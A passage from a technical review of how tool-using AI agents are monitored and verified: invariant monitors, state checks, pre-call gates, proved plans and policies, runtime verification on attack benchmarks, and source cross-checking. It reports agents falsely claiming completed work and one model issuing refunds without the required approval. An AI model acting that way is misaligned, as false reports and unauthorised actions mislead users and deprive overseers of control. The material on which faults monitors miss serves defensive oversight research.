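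The monitor may perform somewhat better on real traffic. In a test on recorded replies from 427 public tools, it flagged 0.80% of the replies it had not learned from. Some of the flagged replies were silent failures, such as one marked successful that contained an "invalid ident" error. About three-quarters of the flags were for unexpected or missing fields, which are often harmless.

Whether the notes are worth having also depends on how many tasks contain a fault. By the central estimates, the notes raise completion by 17.2 points on faulty tasks and have no net effect on clean ones, so they would never lower overall completion. At the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, they raise it by only 11.25 points on faulty tasks and lower it by 5.26 on clean ones. The notes then help overall only when 11.25p exceeds 5.26(1 − p), where p is now the share of tasks with a fault. That requires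 faults in about 32% of tasks, and few operators would keep using tools that fail so often.

An alarm that is correct half the time may be good enough for a warning, but withholding every flagged result would discard almost as many good results as bad ones. Dip and colleagues therefore base the harness's response on the evidence for the invariant. If a mined invariant held on n clean examples, they estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). Their harness withholds a result only when this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. None of their mined invariants had that many, so those invariants produced only warnings. The counting identity follows from logic, so they assign it a false-alarm rate of zero, and the harness withholds any count that violates it.

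### Errors that invariants cannot see

The 79.6% detection rate applies to faults much like those the invariants describe. For a harder test, Panthi and Abdelfattah used eight fault types drawn from a published account of failures in a live agent system. The person who wrote the faults had not seen the invariant classes, and detection fell to 46%. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that made plausible changes to text. It missed all eight truncated outputs.

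It also caught only one of nine faults that replaced an identifier with another. Mined invariants test whether the parts of a result are consistent with each other, so they can miss a consistent record of the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's database returns the price, dates and status of order 4418 under the number 4417. The result passes because the echoed number matches the request, the price is positive, and the dates are in order. The false "delivered" in the parcel case passes for the same reason, and detecting either error requires a second source.

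Completion rates did not reveal the damage in this test either. Without notes, agents finished about two-thirds of the tasks. The researchers could trace the corrupted value in 122 runs. In at least 27 of those, it reached a later tool call or the final answer, and 17 of those 27 runs still counted as successes.

Dip and colleagues found that mined invariants were nearly useless when a service ignored a filter and returned too high a count. The wrong count was still a positive whole number in the right field, so the invariants rarely caught it. They fired on 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the clean ones. Agents gave wrong answers in 72.2% of runs with Outcome Monitors and 74.0% without.

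The counting identity detected these faults, but warning the agent did not reliably prevent wrong answers. After a warning, the seven open-weight models still answered wrongly in 70.1% of runs. Among newer models, a warning cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. When the harness withheld the count instead, wrong answers fell to 1.7% for the open-weight models and to between 0% and 1.4% for the three GPT-5.6 models. Withholding the count also reduced the open-weight models' correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4% of faulty runs, and they otherwise answered that they could not determine the count.

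Even checking an exact identity misses a fault that affects the results consistently. Suppose a search for orders from Newport also counts those from Newport News. The search for orders from anywhere else then leaves out both places, and the two counts still add up to the total. Dip and colleagues tested their method on six new fault types that they wrote after finalizing it. Two of the six never set off the check, and wrong answers across all six fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

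### Comparing the final state with the report

The same approach can test the state of a system after an agent has acted. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. No tool returned a wrong result, so only checking the booking record exposes the failure.

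ThinkingBox is a test environment that makes this comparison automatically. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used it for 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the records, and at the end ThinkingBox compares the whole database with the state a correct run would leave. An agent may reach that state in any way, but a missing change, a wrong value or an unrequested change counts as a failure. For thirty of the tasks, a language model also judges a narrow point about the final message, such as whether it says that a room preference is subject to availability.

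Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent had declared the task done, had called at least one tool that changes records, and had received no explicit error in its last tool result. The database differed from the expected state in 98.95% of failures, largely because a mismatch defines failure for most tasks. A field held a wrong value in 77.61% of failures, the agent had made an unrequested change in 43.30%, and a required change was missing in 25.36%.

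The 67% figure is the share of failures that looked complete. An operator would find it more useful to know the share of complete-looking runs that failed, which was at least 56%. That is the share if all 41,827 successes looked complete, alongside the 53,697 failures that did. The weaker models in the sample raise this figure.

Some of these false reports followed a visible error. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for edit access. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the permissions. Li and colleagues found no new access record and no support ticket. A harness could have caught this by checking the access record before delivering the message.

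State checks can also pass a run that misleads the user. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict doesn't depend on the final message, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. Comparing the message with the record catches a mismatch whether the mistake is in the message or in the change.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has a copy of the correct final database. A shop can still check narrower conditions on its records, such as whether the payment ledger shows a single refund of the right amount. But that check can't establish that the customer was owed the refund.

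Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* gives an example of that gap. A traveller asked to move from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy required a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. The model's report matched the records, so comparing the two would have passed all 15 attempts. ThinkingBox failed them because the task writers had built the approval rule into the expected state.

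## Checking an action before it is carried out

A check on the records can find the traveller's unapproved refund only after the money has gone back. A gate can block the refund call before it runs, if someone has written the rule in a form a program can test.

### Gates over a single call

The simplest gate is a function of the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the records:

g(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

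In the refund case, a gate might reject any refund larger than the amount the customer paid. The gate reads the records but changes nothing. If it rejects a refund, the harness doesn't run the tool, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such gates on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. The tools in these tasks can carry out actions that the airline's policy forbids, because the policy appears only in the agent's instructions. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, whether or not the policy allows that. When GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, worked without gates, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool returning an error. In these cases the tools had worked as designed and carried out a forbidden request.

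With four gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs in each condition. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The newer and stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not replicate that result, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

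Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where at least one gate fired, on which GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gates differed greatly in quality. The audit in this table counts a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the call.

| Gate | What it rejects | Rejections | Correct rejections |
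|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flown flights make ineligible | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read in the session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Ordinary code is deterministic, so a badly written rule blocks the same legitimate request every time. Reddy and colleagues also removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five. Success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any of the others, although some of these small changes may be due to chance.

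An agent may still fail a task after a gate correctly rejects its call. On one task, the agent kept making calls that the gate rejected instead of finding a permitted alternative, and it failed all five attempts. To break such loops, the gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives feedback after the second flagged call that instructs the agent to reply to the user and stop calling the tool.

Gates helped most clearly when the user's account conflicted with the records. In one task, the user gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without a gate solved it in at most one of 16 runs, while agents with a gate solved it in all 16, because the gate took the time from the database. A stricter prompt would not have helped, because the agent knew the rule but had the wrong facts.

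For the other failures, a sterner prompt might have worked as well as a gate, but Reddy and colleagues did not test one. They wrote and tested their gates on the same tasks, and the second set of runs changed only the random seeds. Some of the gain may come from the explanation given with a rejection, which guides the agent's next attempt. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks chosen for their many violations, the same runs showed a gain of 30.0 points instead of 12.4.

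### Tools that already refuse, and gates that crash

In τ²-bench's retail tasks, many tools enforce the shop's rules themselves. A forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing, so a gate repeats a check the tool already makes. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight of these tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The difference could be due to chance, and much of it came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected retries. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, their gate never fired in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 51.0% with the gate and 52.5% without it. These two negative controls suggest that an operator who can change the tool should put the rule in the tool.

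If one of these gates crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call through, which is known as failing open. This prevents a bug in the gate from blocking legitimate work, but the call goes ahead without that gate's check. The Lean guardrail of Sankar and colleagues does the opposite and denies a call if data it needs are missing.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of agent software, attributes 44% of the conflicting verdicts it found to failing open, which means letting an action proceed when the check itself fails. In one program, an optional safety check reported its own failures as ordinary approvals. Two later guards would have blocked the call on an error, but no error reached them. Failing open is reasonable for a lookup, which does little harm if it goes ahead unchecked. For a refund, a delay while someone repairs the check usually does less harm than a wrong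 payment.

### Turning a written policy into gates

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, which becomes slow when a policy has dozens of clauses. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the policy text, then used ordinary code to look for unworkable rules, of which there were many. One clause said the agent must authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past the start. Another rule required the user's confirmation before read-only calls such as checking a flight's status.

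The code repaired or rejected 36.7% of the extracted airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules for structural faults like these. After all the filters, 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates survived. Structural tests can't find a rule that works as written but blocks the wrong things, so Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules over recordings of agents working without gates. In a development domain, the replay exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs.

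The resulting gates reduced violations in the airline tasks from 234 of 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) to 3 of 116 (2.6%). Compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, so the gates mainly removed forbidden ones. In the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Retail agents could still break the policy even though their tools enforce many rules, probably because those tools cannot check whether a customer has confirmed a change.

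In Yu and colleagues' system, a rule that requires a fact blocks the call when that fact is missing, but a rule that prohibits the call if a fact is true lets it pass. For example, "Cancel only if the customer has insurance" blocks a cancellation when the insurance field is blank, while "Do not cancel if a flight has departed" allows one when the departure field is blank. An operator who wants both rules to block has to rewrite the prohibition to require proof that no flight has departed.

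### Proving a plan before it runs

A gate that inspects one call at a time might block the third step of a task after the first two have already changed records. The system described in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan and checks the plan before any tool runs.

The check applies design by contract to each tool, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. Here is a constructed plan for refunding whatever remains of an order:

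1. Look up the order to get two amounts, *paid* and *refunded*.
2. Set *amount* = *paid* − *refunded*.
3. If *amount* > 0, refund *amount*. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the lookup guarantees 0 ≤ *refunded* ≤ *paid*, and the refund tool requires 0 < *amount* ≤ *paid*. When the plan reaches the refund, the condition in step 3 ensures that *amount* is above zero. Since *refunded* is at least zero, *amount*, which equals *paid* − *refunded*, cannot exceed *paid*. The precondition therefore holds for every possible order, including untested ones.

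The refund tool's postcondition is that the new refunded total equals the old total plus *amount*:

*refunded* + (*paid* − *refunded*) = *paid*

The customer gets back exactly what they paid. Without the condition in step 3, the plan would issue a refund of zero for an order with 40 dollars paid and 40 already refunded. That would violate the precondition, so the verifier would reject the plan.

He and colleagues automate such reasoning with Dafny, a program verifier. Dafny checks that every call in the plan meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck partway, and that every path through it obeys the policy. A policy rule can cover several calls. One airline rule requires that before each cancellation *c* there is a check *d* that the passenger has not yet flown:

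for every *c* there is a *d* such that *d* comes before *c*, both concern the same booking, and *d* returned "true"

To test this, the verifier keeps a symbolic log of the calls along each path. If the log contains a booking cancellation (*c*) with no matching check (*d*), the proof fails. The model receives the reason for the failure and can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes in full, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one.

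The agent can depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also has a monitor that tests each proposed call against the same rules and blocks violations. After a block, the agent looks in the plan for another permitted route. The monitor tests each result against the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if the result fails, because the proof would rest on a false assumption.

This table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested. Toolathlon consists of long tasks, and the ones used here involve files, documents and a command line.

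| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Toolathlon, 43 tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

Soteria adds more overhead in conversations because the agent needs a new plan after each user message. With Opus, planning took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and the agent wastes fewer steps.

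The large gain in retail came mostly from having a plan. Without one, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a person, and it called the expected tool in only 57% of the tasks that required a change. In Toolathlon, by contrast, enforcing the rules reduced the number of tasks Opus completed, from 13 of 43 without a guardrail to 8 with Soteria. Soteria still comes out ahead in the table because only 5 of those 13 tasks were completed without breaking a rule.

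He and colleagues also added the components one at a time in the airline tasks, using two smaller models. Verifying the plan raised violation-free completion from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. Building plans from reusable, already verified parts raised the figures to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. With Gemini, the gain from the monitor came entirely from removing violations in tasks that the agent was already completing.

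A plain rule monitor comes fairly close to the full Soteria system on violation-free completion. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget for revising plans, Soteria averaged 50.8%, while AgentSpec, an existing monitor that checks hand-written rules before each call, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. However, 91.2% of AgentSpec's runs were free of violations, compared with 100% of Soteria's.

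### Proving a policy for every sequence of actions

Soteria needs tools whose names and arguments reveal what they do. A coding agent may instead run a script that reads and changes files in ways its command line doesn't show. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holding its network requests. It infers what the command did from the operating system's records and translates this into a few abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

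The policy uses labels that move with the data. An agent may upload a public report, but if it copies a sensitive inventory into that report, the report is also labeled sensitive and Tether denies the same upload command. A gate that checked only the command would treat both uploads alike.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean 4 and proved seven invariants that hold however many allowed actions an agent takes. A simplified version of one proof can be done by hand. The labels are ordered Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and T is the highest label of anything the agent has read. In this version, the policy allows the agent to read or receive only data labeled Sensitive or lower, and the invariant is that T never reaches Secret.

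Suppose T is at most Sensitive at the start and after n actions. If the next action reads or receives data with label L, T becomes the higher of T and L, neither of which is above Sensitive. No other action changes T. The invariant therefore holds after n + 1 actions, and by induction after any number. The real policy has 24 rules, and a language model helped write its proofs, but Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

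In a test on recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and blocked something in 74 of 1,590 benign ones (4.7%). The language-model monitor built into Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and flagged 9.7% of the benign ones. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% and flagged 3.5%.

These results cover only runs in which Tether could trace and translate every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of trajectories on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, because doing so requires understanding the content of a change. They also refined the policy against benchmark runs, so its error rates on unfamiliar work may be higher. They expect most of the actions blocked in actual use to be benign, because real attacks are rare.

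The proof also assumes that Tether correctly translates operating-system records into abstract actions. If Tether misses a copy operation, the copy doesn't get the label, and the policy may allow an upload that it should deny. Automated tests found operations that early versions missed, and the researchers fixed those omissions. When the records are ambiguous, Tether assumes the worst case. For example, an agent that searches a whole disk for a word opens secret files, so Tether treats it as having read them and blocks its later actions. Tracing also slowed the experiments considerably.

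Tether can prove only that something bad never happens, not that a required action, such as sending a refund the shop has promised, eventually will. Soteria can check some requirements of this kind, such as that an agent reads a file back after writing it, because it examines a finite plan and inspects the whole log at the end.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

Whether a payment is acceptable often depends on what happened before it, such as whether the customer approved it or where the payee's details came from. Runtime verification is an established method for checking such rules against a log of events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied it to recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two benchmarks of attacks on agents. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a type of risky action.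 The rule for destructive actions is:

always, for every *a*: if *a* is destructive, someone approved *a* earlier

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of those in STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%, with a confidence interval from 22.0% to 37.8%. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about 2% of the flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules accurate enough to select runs for human review but not to block actions. They replayed recorded runs, so their study can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

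The main problem was the data. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, and a list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. In τ-bench, where agents have to ask before making changes, 52.5% of 1,980 runs include an approval before the change. Neither benchmark records real times, so a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old" could not be tested.

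A rule can better distinguish harmful actions from benign ones when the log shows where a value came from. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer with one that flagged transfers to payees who did not appear in earlier account data. Alarms on benign runs fell from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

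The rule works only if the account data are genuine. Its first version accepted any text formatted like an account record, and false records could reverse 94% of its alarms. A stricter version accepted a payee only from the reply to a lookup the agent had actually made, and it passed all of the same tests. The two versions gave identical results on ordinary runs, so a test without false records would have missed the difference. The stricter rule still fails if the lookup tool itself returns a wrong payee.

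Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent logs record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after the action. The harness already has access to these fields when it calls a tool, so recording them would add little overhead.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof shows that a plan or policy meets its written specification, but the specification may not match what the operator wants. For example, one of Soteria's airline rules grants $100 per person in the booking for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula He and colleagues list accepts either amount, and a separate formula requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore satisfy both formulas while paying a couple $200 for a delayed flight, when the policy allows $100.

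The researchers counted Soteria's violations using the same formulas that its monitor enforces. Their count of zero therefore confirms that the monitor works, but it would miss a payment like the one above. Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark, and He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results. Operators can expect to do the same after launch.

Careful readers can also disagree about what a policy means, and no verifier can settle which reading its writers intended. In one airline run, an agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. According to He and colleagues, the upgrade was a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the benchmark gave the run full marks because the final database matched its reference, which suggests that the benchmark's designers expected the upgrade. Yu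 and colleagues measured a violation rate of 66.3% before adding gates, but the rate drops to 36.8% if the policy is read as letting one confirmation cover a batch of changes.

Some rules can't be stated formally. A gate can compare an amount or a date with a limit, but it can't easily determine whether a customer's reason for cancelling counts as a medical emergency. *Think Before You Act* therefore combines two checks before each change. Ordinary code first tests the parts of the policy that can be checked against the records, and a language model then answers questions about the rest, so the combined verdict is less certain than a proof.

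As in the parcel case, even a complete specification can't correct a wrong record. In the constructed refund plan, suppose a customer paid $40 and a colleague has already refunded it, but the database still shows $0 refunded. That false zero satisfies the lookup's guarantee, 0 ≤ *refunded* ≤ *paid*, so the plan sets the amount to $40. Every precondition is true of the recorded values, and the customer is refunded twice. Any further rule over the same database would use the same false zero.

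## Cross-checking a result with a second source

A false record may satisfy every rule in its own database and still contradict a record kept elsewhere. For example, the shop's record may say "delivered" while the carrier's says "in transit". The shop then has to decide how much to trust each record.

### Weighing two sources that disagree

Bayes' rule can do this by starting from the odds, before anyone looks at the records, that the parcel was not delivered. Each record multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that record if the parcel was not delivered, divided by the chance of seeing it if the parcel was delivered.

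Suppose half of the customers who report a missing parcel are right, so the starting odds that the parcel is missing are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the database is right 90% of the time and the carrier's tool 95%, whether or not the parcel arrived, and that their errors are independent. The database reports "delivered", which has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, for the parcel being missing. The carrier's tool reports "in transit", which has a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

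odds = 1 × 1/9 × 19 = 2.11

P(not delivered) = 2.11 / (1 + 2.11) = 0.679

The result favors the more accurate source, but there is still almost a one in three chance that the customer has the parcel. Whether a 0.679 probability that the customer is right is high enough to pay depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. That probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one in five of these customers is right, the same two records give a probability of 0.345.

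The shop can partly test these assumptions against its logs. With accuracies of 90% and 95%, the two tools should disagree on 14% of parcels (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95). If they disagree on 30%, either the accuracies are wrong or the tools often describe different things.

A single probability can also hide a conflict. If two sources that are each right 99% of the time contradict each other about a claim that started at 50%, the probability stays at 50%, the same as with no evidence. But such a contradiction should occur only about 2% of the time, so it deserves a closer look. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) therefore records unresolved disagreement between documents as a separate quantity instead of averaging it away.

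### When the second source is a copy

Suppose the agent then opens the carrier's public tracking page, which is also right 95% of the time and lists the parcel as in transit too. How much this adds to the agent's confidence depends on where the page gets its status.

| Origin of the page's status | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the parcel was not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the tracking tool | 19 | 0.976 |
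| Copied from the tool's feed half the time, otherwise independent | 1.86 | 0.797 |
| Always copied from the tool's feed | 1 | 0.679 |

In the middle row, the page copies the tool half the time. When the tool shows "in transit", a page that copies it always matches. A page that doesn't copy matches with probability 0.95 if the parcel was not delivered and 0.05 if it was. Averaging over copying and not copying gives 0.975 and 0.525, a ratio of 1.86.

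If the half-copying page disagreed with the original by showing "delivered", it would count as a fully independent source, because a copy would have matched. The chance that the parcel was not delivered would then fall to 0.10.

There is a standard formula for larger groups, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take as their starting point. If k measurements have normally distributed errors with the same variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the group is worth

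k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, three measurements are worth 1.5, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a method that applies the same discount to sources with a shared origin.

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three reports are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones, compared with 1.88 by the formula. At 0.6, they are equivalent to 1.27, compared with 1.36.

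Many systems use a cruder rule and tell the model to count each source once. This is exactly right only when reports from the same source are pure copies. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources, with and without this instruction. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and it moved their answers further from the correct probability. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse in those cases, but improved them when the reports were pure copies. An operator should therefore find out how the sources are related before telling an agent how to count them.

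Repetition can badly mislead models that aren't told the reports share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to go on. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims when one outlet carried the report and 71% when three outlets carried identical copies. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that all three copies were reprints of one wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero, but made no significant difference to the two smaller models.

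Removing the copies before the model reads them worked better for those smaller models. In a test with real news articles, this cut phi4's acceptance of copied false claims from around 60% to 9%, although phi4 also accepted slightly fewer true ones. The hard part is finding the copies. A detector based on shared wording linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, but it missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues had to add a second test, which looks for names that did not appear in the earlier article.

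Business records are easier to trace if each one lists its sources. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes tracing every record back to its original sources and treating two records as independent only if they share none. Under this rule, the shop's database and the carrier's tool are not independent if both depend on the driver's scan. The rule is cautious, since it doesn't count the half-copying page as support at all, even though that page raised the probability from 0.679 to 0.797.

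### Estimating accuracy without known answers

The shop could measure its tools' accuracy by phoning a sample of customers. If it has at least three sources, it may be able to estimate accuracy without any known answers, using a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It repeats two steps:

1. Estimate the right answer for each parcel, at first by a simple vote.
2. Estimate each source's accuracy from how often it matches those answers, then return to step 1 and give more weight to the accurate sources.

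The process stops when the estimates settle. It is an instance of expectation maximisation, a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data (here, the true answers) are missing.

It may seem circular, but the pattern of agreement does contain the necessary information. Take three sources with two possible answers and independent errors. If sources 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

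a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together the three equations can be solved:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the database and the carrier agree on 86% of parcels, the database and a third source on 74%, and the carrier and the third source on 77%. The right-hand side is then 0.72 × 0.48 / 0.54 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the database is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 95% for the carrier and 80% for the third source.

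The shop can't work out how accurate two sources are just from how often they agree. An agreement rate of 86% fits accuracies of 90% and 95%, but also 86% and 100%. Even with three sources, the shop must assume that they are right more often than wrong, because reversing every answer would leave the agreement rates unchanged.

The method fails when sources copy the same data. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies the key assumption in Dawid and Skene's model as the sources' errors being independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose two sources copy one feed that is right 80% of the time, and a separate source is right 95% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the separate source on 77% of parcels. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 77% for the separate source.

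*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of the method on nine small language models answering 1,560 questions. With one answer per model, a plain majority vote was right 63.0% of the time. Weighting the votes using weights estimated without known answers raised this to 72.3%, close to the 73.0% from weights based on known answers. With eight answers sampled from each model to gauge its confidence, the method reached 76.9%, slightly above the best single model's 75.0%.

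The resulting probabilities were far too high, averaging 99.1% for the chosen answer when the method was right only 76.9% of the time. The models shared more mistakes than the method assumes, a problem that also affects model-based checkers. The method also counted eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. A shop could use such weights to choose the more likely status, but it shouldn't use the probabilities to decide on a refund until it has compared them with real outcomes.

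### How many sources a majority needs

A majority vote doesn't require knowing how accurate each source is, only how many sources can be faulty at most. If at most f sources are faulty and the rest return the right answer, 2f + 1 sources are enough, because the f + 1 correct ones outvote the faulty ones even if the faulty ones all agree. Tolerating one faulty source takes three sources, and tolerating two takes five. The shop has only two statuses, so it can detect a fault but can't use a vote to decide which status is right.

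The agent needs more sources if some may not reply. If up to f of n sources may be faulty, the agent can count on only n − f replies. The sources that haven't replied may be slow rather than faulty, so up to f of the replies it receives may still be wrong. The correct replies are certain to outnumber the wrong ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, which requires at least 3f + 1 sources.

Fewer sources are enough if wrong answers never match, as when faults scramble a long number at random. Any two matching answers must then be right, and f + 2 sources guarantee such a pair if at most f are faulty. This doesn't help with the parcel because it has only two possible statuses, so any two wrong answers match.

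These numbers count separate origins, so five websites that display one feed count as one source because they all fail together. A majority of weak sources can also be wrong. If two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time contradict one that is right 95% of the time, the vote favours the pair, but Bayes' rule with even starting odds gives the single source a 78% chance of being right.

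*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies a similar bound to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search. Its system divides the documents into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A corrupted document can affect only its own group's answer. In a simple vote, each changed answer reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so a lead of more than 2f votes survives f corrupted documents.

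The groups must not overlap too much. In its default test, *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples groups of three from eight documents, one of which is poisoned. The poisoned document appears in 21 of the 56 possible groups, so most groups are clean. With two poisoned documents, 36 of the 56 groups would contain at least one, and a simple majority vote across groups would no longer be safe.

### Checking that the sources answer the same question

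Weighting and voting both assume that the sources answer the same question, but sources may disagree because they use different dates, definitions or scopes. This is common even where the facts seem simple. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports surprisingly frequent disagreement between websites about stocks and flights.

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators read the search results for 458 queries and decide whether the results differed and, if so, why. Each kind of difference calls for its own response.

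| Relation between the results | Queries | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" for the Titanic's departure | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | The biggest airport by area or by passengers | Give both answers and explain the difference |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Present each side neutrally |
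| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Use the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | A wrong release date for a television season | Ignore the false source |

Only 5 of the 297 conflicts came from a false source. Cattan and colleagues picked queries likely to produce disagreement, and search engines rank unreliable pages lower, so a shop's tools may produce a very different mix of conflicts. Still, a checker that treats every disagreement as an error will often discard a correct result.

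The parcel's two statuses could both be correct. One may be older than the other. The shop may count a parcel left at a pickup point as delivered, while the carrier waits until the customer collects it. Or the order may consist of two parcels, only one of which has arrived. Before it applies any weights, a harness can compare the timestamps and parcel numbers in ordinary code and check a written list of what each status means in each system.

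Models are less dependable at identifying the type of conflict. Cattan and colleagues found that telling a model the correct type raised the share of suitable responses by 24 points on average, but having the model predict the type itself raised it by only 9. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test with newer models in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type correctly for 70.0% of queries, and eleven cheaper models built for this kind of classification scored between 50.0% and 67.0%.

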